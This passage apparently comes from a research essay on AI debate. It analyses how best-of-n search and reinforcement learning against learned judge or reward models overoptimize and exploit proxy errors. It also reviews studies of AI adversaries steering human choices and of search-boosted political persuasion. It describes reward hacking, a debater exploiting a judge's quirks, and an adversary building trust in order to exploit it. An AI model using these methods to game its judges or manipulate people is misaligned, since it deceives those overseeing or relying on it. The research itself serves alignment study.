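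To compare the jury consultant's strikes with the search over drafts, suppose everybody reports their confidence in one side on a scale from 0 to 100. If people in the jury pool differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, the strikes shift the average by about 3 points. If the drafts' effects on the judge have a standard deviation of 10 points, the search gains 12 points. If that standard deviation is only 1 point, the search gains 1.2 points, which is less than the strikes gain.

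The two gains are equal when

$$\rho \times 3.24 \times \sigma_{\text{arguments}} = \rho \times 0.42 \times \sigma_{\text{jurors}}$$

which gives $\sigma_{\text{arguments}} \approx 0.13\,\sigma_{\text{jurors}}$, or 2.6 points in this example. The spread among arguments would have to be less than about an eighth of the spread among jurors for the search to gain less than the strikes.

That requirement is modest, though a debater's drafts might not always meet it. A thousand drafts that quote the same passage with slightly different wording could easily differ by less than 2.6 points. Drafts that rely on different passages or different reasoning would probably differ by more. Mock-jury studies like Hepburn's can't show how much drafts differ, because every participant read the same case.

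The correlation cancels out of this calculation only because we assumed the same value for the debater and the consultant. But predicting people well from a questionnaire is little evidence that one can predict a judge's reaction to a new argument. If the debater's correlation were 0.1 and the consultant's stayed at 0.37, the break-even spread would rise to nearly half the spread among jurors.

The calculation also shows how much the rules of jury selection limit a consultant's gain. With six strikes the factor is 0.42, but a consultant who could choose a single juror from 1,000 people would have a factor of 3.24, the same as the debater's.

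### Where the formula breaks down

The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation when a side removes 6 people from a panel of 24, because the candidates involved are fairly ordinary. It is less reliable when a debater keeps only the best of 10,000 drafts, because the result then depends on the far end of the distribution, where small departures from the assumptions can greatly change the estimated gain.

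#### Near-duplicates

The formula assumes the drafts are independent, but language models often produce similar drafts. If 1,000 drafts are only 16 different arguments with minor changes in wording, the expected gain is that of 16 drafts, about half the gain from 1,000 independent ones.

The KL formula goes wrong in the same way. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes. This happens when a system can write only two outputs, each half of the time. Once the search reliably finds the better one, more drafts add nothing, but the value of the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ keeps growing. A developer who reports only the number of drafts, or the KL divergence calculated from it, may therefore overstate how hard the debater has searched.

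#### Heavy-tailed errors

If the judge model's errors are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a very high score is good evidence of a good draft. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values more often, because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the highest score among 10,000 drafts may belong to a mediocre draft that the model greatly overrates.

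Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove an extreme version of this. They write the score as $V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error, and ask what happens to the average $V$ of outputs whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, then under mild conditions

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

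In the limit, choosing outputs with extremely high scores is no better than choosing at random. But if the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen outputs grows without bound.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-n when the true value has a maximum and the errors are independent of that value. With normal errors, the winner's expected value climbs towards the maximum as the number of candidates grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average of an unselected candidate, so if a small search helps at all, there is a best number of candidates, and searching beyond it gives a lower expected value. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, this decline was clear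 when the tails were very heavy, but when they were only slightly heavier than those of a normal distribution, the value was still rising at 512.

It is unclear how common such errors are in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that one reward model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were approximately normally distributed. They also ran an automated search for text with unusually high scores. The highest score it found was only 2.24, compared with 0.33 for typical responses, and the chatbot would practically never have written the text that received it. This suggests that the model's errors were light-tailed too. But they tested only two fairly small reward models and could not search every possible text.

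Heavy tails can also help a debater if they are in the arguments' real effects rather than in the errors. Perhaps most arguments barely move the judge and a few have a very large effect. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of distributions in which the expected maximum grows in proportion to $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. At $\theta = 2$ the growth is like that of a normal distribution. At $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, going from 16 draws to 10,000 multiplies the expected maximum by more than seven, compared with about two for a normal distribution. With tails that heavy, there would be much less reason to prioritize $\rho$ and $\sigma$ over $n$.

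#### A correlation that falls at the extremes

The formula uses one value of $\rho$ for all drafts. A developer would normally estimate $\rho$ from typical drafts, but a large search selects atypical ones. Gui and colleagues point out that with only 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time.

Suppose the judge model is informative only up to the 99th percentile, which is 2.33 standard deviations above average, so that drafts it ranks higher are no better than a draft at that percentile. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts would then gain about $2.33\rho\sigma$ instead of $3.24\rho\sigma$, and choosing from 10,000 would gain no more. The overall correlation would hardly change, because the other 99% of drafts would behave as before.

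The relationship can also reverse. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers in which greater length always goes with higher quality. The model gives longer answers higher scores at any length, so a search finds answers far longer than any in the training data, even though the extra length no longer improves them. They think failures of this kind, rather than random noise, explain most of the decline they measured under strong search.

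Reversals can occur without heavy-tailed errors if the model makes larger errors on bad drafts than on good ones, because the drafts with the most variable scores tend to produce the highest score in a large sample. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can then do worse than choosing at random, even when every error is normally distributed. In one of their failing simulations, the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, so a good result on an ordinary accuracy test does not rule out this failure.

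Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this problem takes over. Suppose that correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

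$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

For a debater, the two groups would be drafts that persuade the real judge and drafts that don't. Suppose the persuasive drafts score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover then comes at about 3,000 drafts if the unpersuasive ones have a standard deviation of 1.25, but at about 7 if it is 1.5. The formula is approximate, especially for numbers as small as 7, but it shows that a modest difference in spread can determine whether a search of 1,000 drafts helps or hurts.

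Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimising a measure too far is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the reverse of what the results on independent errors would suggest.

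Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in practice. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers to see whether the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than average. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations, all in programming. The result is mildly reassuring for small searches, but each question had only 32 candidate answers, so a fault confined to the top thousandth of scores would hardly ever appear. A debater choosing among 10,000 drafts would encounter such a fault almost every time.

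## When does search start to exploit the model instead of the judge?

A debater that searches harder against a learned judge model will keep finding arguments with higher scores, but after some point those arguments may do worse with the real judge. Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure where this happens, and most later work on overoptimization follows their design.

### Finding the peak

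Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. As they searched for answers that a proxy scored highly, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

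One example from Gao and colleagues is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 drafts and an answer about a tornado from 100. The proxy scored the tornado answer far above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model, which stands in for the judge, scored it far below (−0.34 against 0.48), so this is model error. From 30,000 drafts, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. That looks more like judge error, because the stand-in judge scored a wrong answer above the right one. The experiment counts such cases as successes, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

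They fitted a curve to each kind of search. Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the distance the search has moved the outputs, and let $R$ be the average gain in gold score. For best-of-n,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the proxy helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly its guidance gets worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very short searches.

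To find the best-of-n peak, set the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero. This gives

$$d^\star = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^\star) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

If $\beta$ halves, the peak is twice as far away and twice as high. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$.

The best-of-n curve is quite flat near its peak. At $x$ times the peak distance, the gain is the maximum gain times $1 - (x-1)^2$. The table applies this to a hypothetical proxy whose curve peaks at 1,000 drafts.

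| Drafts | Distance, as a multiple of $d^\star$ | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 118 | 0.8 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 1.3 | 91% |
| 1.6 million | 1.5 | 75% |

A debater using best-of-n with this proxy would lose little by searching 60 times too hard. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it can move the debater much further from its starting point. In the first training round of the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats, a distance best-of-n cannot reach in practice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later evidence that methods which train a chatbot directly on preferences also overoptimize, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data.

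Larger proxies gave better results in both kinds of search, mainly because $\beta$ fell as they grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A model that gives every choice a 50% chance has a prediction loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the average loss only to 0.686. Going over the same comparisons four times lowered it to 0.684, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

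A 6-billion-parameter chatbot wrote better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one before any search, so it had less to gain from searching, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that a more capable debater wouldn't exploit its judge model sooner, although the experiment compared only two sizes.

### Why noise alone can't explain the fall

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using four kinds of Goodhart effect, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

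Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. As the selection formula showed, when the noise is independent and normal, the winning draft's average real effect is lower than its score but still rises with it. This noise can make the gold curve less steep but can't make it turn down.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with success without causing it. For example, if past winners wrote longer arguments because they knew more about the subject, a search that picks longer drafts gains nothing from the extra length. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like noise in their data.

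Extremal Goodhart occurs when a search goes beyond the range of outputs the model learned from, as in the earlier example of ever longer answers. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to this effect, and they think $\beta$ mostly measures it.

In adversarial Goodhart, a system deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Their finding about chatbot size is therefore only limited reassurance about a capable AI debater.

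A fall in the real effect after its peak is good evidence that the proxy has failed on unusual outputs, but heavy-tailed noise can also cause one. Kwa and colleagues proved that, in the limit, such noise takes the real effect back to the average of an unselected draft. Independent noise of any kind can't take best-of-n below that average, because if every draft faces the same distribution of errors, a better draft always has at least as good a chance of getting the top score as a worse one.

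Some searches end with worse results than they started with. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points after reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. Errors in the proxy that were independent of the answers would not explain this, so the proxy must have given higher scores to something that correlated with being wrong.

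An imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true score fall as the search grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every output by the same amount, which doesn't harm best-of-n because the ranking stays the same. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible curves for the true score as a search grows: rising throughout, falling throughout, rising then falling, or falling then rising. They state that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point whatever the true score is. This is too general, because if the true score rises, falls and rises again along the proxy's ranking, the curve can do the same. Their result does hold when the true score changes direction only once along that ranking.

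### How much can a given number of verdicts support?

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't find a clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a share $p$ of them relevant. The system learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses and may move at most $K$ nats from its original behaviour. Then

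$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first term in the minimum is the familiar limit on how far a search can go, and the second is a limit on what the data can support. To prove the second, note that the $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Because the true values are independent, the comparisons contain no information about responses that weren't compared, so choosing one of the uncompared responses gains nothing on average. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. The system can therefore gain no more than the best of these would give, or nothing if they are all worse than average.

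Call that best possible gain $Z$. For any positive number $t$, the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most the sum of the averages for the separate responses, plus 1 for the option of no gain:

$$E[e^{tZ}] \le (1 + 2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Since $e^{tE[Z]}$ is never larger than $E[e^{tZ}]$, taking logarithms gives

$$E[Z] \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

With the best choice of $t$, the right-hand side becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. The proof doesn't depend on how the system learns from the comparisons, so no training method can exceed the ceiling under these assumptions.

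Aouad and colleagues also show how to get reasonably close to the ceiling. Their method takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair, and delivers the winner. The table gives the ceiling and the method's gain when the verdicts contain no noise.

| Comparisons ($M$) | Ceiling at $p = 1$ | Gain from comparing every pair, $p = 1$ | Ceiling at $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7σ | 1.3σ | 0.8σ |
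| 2,000 | 4.1σ | 2.3σ | 2.7σ |
| 200,000 | 5.1σ | 3.1σ | 4.1σ |

Once $pM$ is large, a hundred times as much data adds little. If only one compared argument in a hundred is relevant to the debate, the debater needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same ceiling. The ceiling also suggests how many drafts are worth searching. At $p = 1$, the data becomes a tighter limit than the number of drafts beyond about 110 drafts for 20 comparisons, and beyond about 11,000 drafts for 2,000 comparisons.

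To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$.

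The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. The square-root form fitted clearly better than a curve in $\ln M$ for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, the two forms were practically tied, with the $\ln M$ curve explaining 99.0% of the variation. The $\ln M$ curve fitted that proxy slightly better when the judge's choices were noisy enough to change about a third of the labels.

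The experiment also departs from the theorem's assumption that the answers' values are independent. Every test answer was new to the proxy, so under that assumption the proxy would have learned nothing about these answers and gained nothing. It did gain, because real reward models generalise. The theorem therefore seems to describe the shape of the returns better than their size, and the figures in the table are only a rough guide.

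Independence matters even more for a debater that exploits a quirk. Suppose a judge is too easily impressed by quotations that leave out the awkward sentence. In 20 comparisons between an argument that uses this trick and one that doesn't, the judge picks the one with the trick 15 times. An unbiased judge would pick it at least that often only about 2% of the time. The debater can then use the trick in thousands of arguments the judge has never seen, on any subject. The theorem doesn't cover a quirk shared by many arguments, and a debater could learn one from far fewer verdicts than it would need to rank individual arguments.

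### One judge supplies few verdicts

Beyond the peak, a debater wins fewer real debates even as its model predicts more wins, so overoptimization limits a debater that searches carelessly. These losses don't show that the judge is easy to fool, because the judge rejected arguments that the model wrongly predicted would win. Showing that the judge makes errors requires debates in which the judge votes for an answer known to be wrong.

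How soon a debater reaches the peak depends largely on the amount of data, and a single human judge can't supply much. If each verdict takes half an hour, 2,000 verdicts take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work, and Gao and colleagues' proxies only began to learn at that number. At the same rate, 200,000 verdicts would take about 50 years.

The threshold may be lower for other models. Gao and colleagues report that some of their unpublished results contradicted the finding that larger proxies needed about as much data as small ones to start learning. A modern language model has also learned a good deal about what people find convincing before it is trained on any verdicts. But it learned this from people other than the judge, who would also supply most of the verdicts in any large training set. The random forest in the mock-juror study had the same limitation, since it was trained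 on one group of people and then used to predict another.

Suppose an argument's effect on a judge is the sum of its effect on people in general and an independent part specific to that judge. If the general part accounts for a share $s$ of the variation, the predictions of a model trained on other people can't have a correlation above $\sqrt{s}$ with the effect on this judge, however much data the model has. At $s = 0.5$ the limit is 0.71, so choosing the best of 1,000 drafts would gain at most 2.3σ, compared with 3.2σ for a perfect model.

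So a model trained on other people is poorly suited to finding weaknesses peculiar to one person, but could still find weaknesses most people share. An AI judge lacks this protection because the debater's developer can ask it for as many verdicts as computing power allows, or let the debater search against the judge itself, as Irving and colleagues did in their test with handwritten digits.

### Can a careful searcher avoid the fall?

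The obvious way to prevent overoptimization is to stop the search early. Khalaf and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best number of drafts, but it needs true scores for a sample of outputs, which for a debater means real verdicts. Reliably detecting a fall in the win rate from 60% to 55% between two search sizes would take about 1,500 verdicts at each size, so locating the peak precisely could take as many verdicts as training the model did.

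But a developer may not need to locate the peak precisely. With the hypothetical proxy that peaks at 1,000 drafts, stopping at 11 would still capture three quarters of the possible gain. So overoptimization is a weak defence against a cautious developer using best-of-n.

Reinforcement learning systems often include a penalty for moving too far from the original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, because a system can get a very high average score by rarely producing a vastly overrated output, which hardly changes its overall behaviour. This didn't work on the reward model they attacked. Using their highest-scoring text in 1% of responses would have moved the system 13 nats from its original behaviour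 and raised the average score by only 0.03.

#### Ensembles

Another option is to train several judge models and distrust arguments on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of several models. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented any visible fall in answer quality under best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers. Averaging the scores did not prevent a fall when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, even the two cautious methods also needed a small distance penalty.

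Ensembles can't detect a mistake that all their members make. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that, for this reason, ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. They did better when each member was pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) than when the members differed only in their final training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors.

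If each of $k$ models has error variance $v$ and any two have errors with correlation $c$, their average score has error variance

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

With $c = 0.5$, even an unlimited number of models removes only half of the error variance. A debater's models could easily have errors this similar, because they would all have learned mainly from people other than the judge. Their agreement would be poor evidence about what the judge will do.

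#### Pessimistic scores

A single reward model can also be used cautiously. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction is badly wrong, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. On a set of school math problems, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. The cautious version peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

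The result may not carry over to debate. Yu and colleagues measured whether answers were correct rather than how a judge ruled, and on these problems the most typical answer was often right. Choosing the most typical of 512 answers, without using the reward model's score, gave 80.3% accuracy. The most typical argument is unlikely to be the most persuasive, so a debater that avoided unusual arguments might miss many of the persuasive ones it was searching for.

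Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a different pessimistic method never gets worse beyond a certain point, however many drafts it considers. They also prove a limit on every method of choosing among drafts with an imperfect model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the model's average squared error on ordinary drafts, and let $C$ measure how rare the desired drafts are. If they make up 1% of what the system writes, $C$ is about 100. In the worst case, the chosen draft falls short of the desired ones by at least

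$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and $C = 100$, the shortfall is 0.25. Caution can stop the real score from falling, but it doesn't supply the information the model lacks. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling likewise holds for ensembles, pessimistic scores and early stopping.

#### Fresh verdicts

Collecting new verdicts during the search does supply information. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this helps, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. Under that assumption, splitting a reinforcement learning search of total length $d$ into $k$ rounds, and retraining the proxy for each one, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to four would therefore help as much as going from four to 16.

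Wolf and colleagues' experiment also showed diminishing returns, with most of the improvement coming by the third round. Training each new proxy on all the preferences collected so far worked better than using only the latest. Restarting the chatbot from its original state each round also helped, because one that had badly overoptimized in an early round often failed to recover. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* studies a variant with random checks against the true reward during the search. According to its subtitle, frequent checks reduce exploitation.

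It also matters which answers the rater is asked to compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question, and 100 small networks predicted which of any two answers a rater would prefer. The rater then chose between the two answers on which the predictions differed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched a chatbot trained on 200,000 choices between answers from the original system. Part of the gain came from updating both the chatbot and its reward model continuously. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction in the number of choices needed when the method uses a million. Their rater was another AI model.

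Aouad and colleagues' theorem assumes that someone chooses all the comparisons in advance, without knowing anything about the responses' values. They leave open what happens when earlier verdicts guide later comparisons. A simple case suggests the difference could be large. With 2,000 noise-free comparisons fixed in advance, their method finds the best of 63 arguments, a gain of 2.3σ. A knockout tournament, in which each winner meets another winner, can use 2,000 noise-free comparisons to find the best of 2,001 arguments, a gain of about 3.4σ. That gain is almost 50% larger for the same number of verdicts, though still below the theorem's ceiling of 4.1σ.

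A debater can't run such a tournament within a single debate, because the judge would have to hear every draft. It could run something similar across many debates with the same judge or with similar people. In debate training, the developer would collect new verdicts anyway to keep the reward accurate, so a debater in training may have much better information about its judge than one limited to a fixed set of old verdicts.

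## Do results found by searching a model carry over to real people?

Researchers can check whether gains against a learned model are real by searching against the model first and then trying the results on people. Transfer is the share of the effect that also appears with people:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{effect on people}}{\text{effect on the model}}$$

Low transfer means the search mostly found errors in the model. High transfer means the model's predictions were accurate even for the unusual inputs the search selected, but it doesn't show that people were wrong to respond as they did.

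### Steering choices in a simple game

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an AI adversary to steer people's choices. Their main game has 100 rounds. In each round the player picks the left or right square and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice the adversary decides which squares will pay. It tries to make the player pick one square, the target, as often as possible. Over the game it must put exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't simply reward the target more often.

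Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary against a model of human players, because training it against people would have taken far too many games. They first trained a small neural network on records of 484 people who had played without an adversary, so that it could predict each player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against it, rewarding the adversary each time the network chose the target. After training, 157 new people, recruited online, played against the adversary. During each game, the frozen network updated a running summary of the player from their choices, and the adversary used this summary to place the next reward.

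The network chose the target in 76.4% of rounds and people chose it in 70%. With 50% as the baseline,

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{70 - 50}{76.4 - 50} \approx 0.76$$

About three quarters of the effect therefore carried over. Measuring both effects in log-odds instead of percentage points gives 72%, so the choice of scale matters little. Dezfouli and colleagues assumed a baseline of 50% because both squares held the same number of rewards, and they didn't compare the players with a control group.

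Simulated games show how the adversary did this. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice them. Once a player had settled on the target, the adversary made the target's rewards less frequent to save some for later, then briefly made them more frequent if the player strayed. Some simulated players tried the other square once, got nothing and went back to the target. The adversary learned to place a reward on the other square just after they left it.

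#### Where the rest of the effect went

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the procedure on 1,000 simulated players that used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. The adversary got the network to choose the target 73.8% of the time and the Q-learning players 73.4% of the time, a transfer of 98%. The adversary's influence therefore carries over almost fully when every player follows the same simple rule. People are harder to model, and Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the 157 people in the test may also have differed from the 484 in the training data.

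The adversary worked well only when it was trained on a model of the right kind of player. The adversary trained for Q-learning got the human-trained network to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, less than a third of the effect of the adversary trained for that network. In the reverse test, the adversary trained for people got Q-learning to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. Both tests used networks, so they don't show how the Q-learning adversary would have done with real people, though it would probably have done badly.

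The adversary's 76% transfer doesn't show that a debater would achieve the same. The adversary had only four options in each round: reward both squares, neither, the left or the right. Most situations it could create would therefore resemble something in the training data. It also saw every choice the player made, so it could recover from a wrong prediction in the next round. A debater that gives a long argument to a silent judge gets no such feedback, and it can choose from an enormous number of arguments.

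Even in the simple game, Dezfouli and colleagues worried that the adversary would push the network into situations that ordinary play had never covered, where its predictions would be poor. They kept their networks small partly for this reason. The problem can be much worse for image models, which have many more possible inputs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes found with machine-learning models also affected how people classified the images, though far less than they affected machines.

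#### Lapses and misplaced trust

Dezfouli and colleagues tested the same approach on two other tasks. In one, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. It had no access to a person's responses during the task and relied on a network trained on 770 earlier players.

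The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for those who saw a random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, where earlier players had made more mistakes, but still spread them out. A cluster of rare shapes would probably have made people more alert. The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, which could hide part of the effect if the adversary pushed some people over that limit.

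The other task was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings returned a lot at first to build trust, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more against 209 people than a strategy of random repayments had. A second adversary, trained to equalize the two sides' earnings, narrowed the gap in games with 155 people. Both did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

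*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied how this kind of steering works, using networks with only four internal units, which are simple enough to map where a player's preference settles if the same outcome keeps recurring. In the game with two choices, an adversary moved the settling point for unrewarded choices from −0.24 to +1.11, so the preference changed sign. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary alters the player's whole pattern of responses rather than nudging one choice at a time.

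In the same study, 36% of players resisted the adversary. A player's behaviour without an adversary predicted their susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60, nearly as strong as the random forest's correlation of 0.63 with mock jurors' verdicts. These results concern who can be steered and how, and don't provide a second estimate of transfer to new people.

### Choosing replies that change opinions

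The largest test of search on real people used political conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in 2025, asked British adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. People then talked to a chatbot that argued for an assigned position, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted seven turns on average. Across three studies there were 76,977 participants, 19 chatbots and 707 issues. (Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people.)

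Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how much a person's opinion would change. At every turn, the chatbot drafted 12 replies in the second study and 20 in the third, then sent the one with the highest predicted change, a method called best-of-n. The studies randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with or without the reward model, so the difference between the groups measures what the search added.

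| Chatbots | Opinion change without search | Added by search |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, second study | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Frontier models, both studies combined | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

The "open" chatbots were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, which Hackenburg and colleagues had trained only for general conversation. The search made them about a third more persuasive, and the smaller one became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Frontier models, the most capable commercial ones at the time, gained only 6%. Their results were also inconsistent, with no detectable effect in the second study (−0.08 points) and a gain of 0.80 points in the third. The increase from 12 to 20 drafts can explain little of this difference, because it raises the expected largest draw only from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations. The two studies also tested partly different models.

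Hackenburg and colleagues also tried imitation, training the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The reward model helped more because it could choose a reply to suit the conversation in progress, or perhaps because it had also learned from unsuccessful conversations.

The main results include the gain with people but not the gain that the reward model predicted, so they don't show how much of the predicted gain carried over. They still show that a model trained mostly on other people's reactions can improve persuasion in a new conversation, even with only a dozen drafts per turn.

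#### Why the frontier models gained less

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from (a smaller $\sigma$ in the selection formula). The gain for open models was 3.7 times as large as for frontier models. The number of drafts can't explain this difference, so it must come mainly from $\sigma$ or from $\rho$, the accuracy of the reward model. A lower $\rho$ for frontier models would be a little surprising, because the reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o, itself a frontier model. But very similar replies are also harder to rank, so $\sigma$ and $\rho$ could both be lower.

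The search may also have had little variation to work with because each chatbot was told to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories or giving facts, and the reward model chose only among replies that followed the same instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think their result is probably a lower bound on what a reward model could add.

In a further analysis that supports this, the researchers trained a random forest to predict opinion change from the combination of chatbot, strategy, training and personal information. They then picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, where each prediction came from a model not trained on that conversation. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Part of the difference comes from using more persuasive chatbots, but the difference is much larger than any gain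 from choosing among similar replies.

If the selection formula held, searching 1,000 replies per turn instead of 12 would double the gain for open models to about 4.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, and overoptimization could reduce or reverse the gain.

#### Does it help to know the person?

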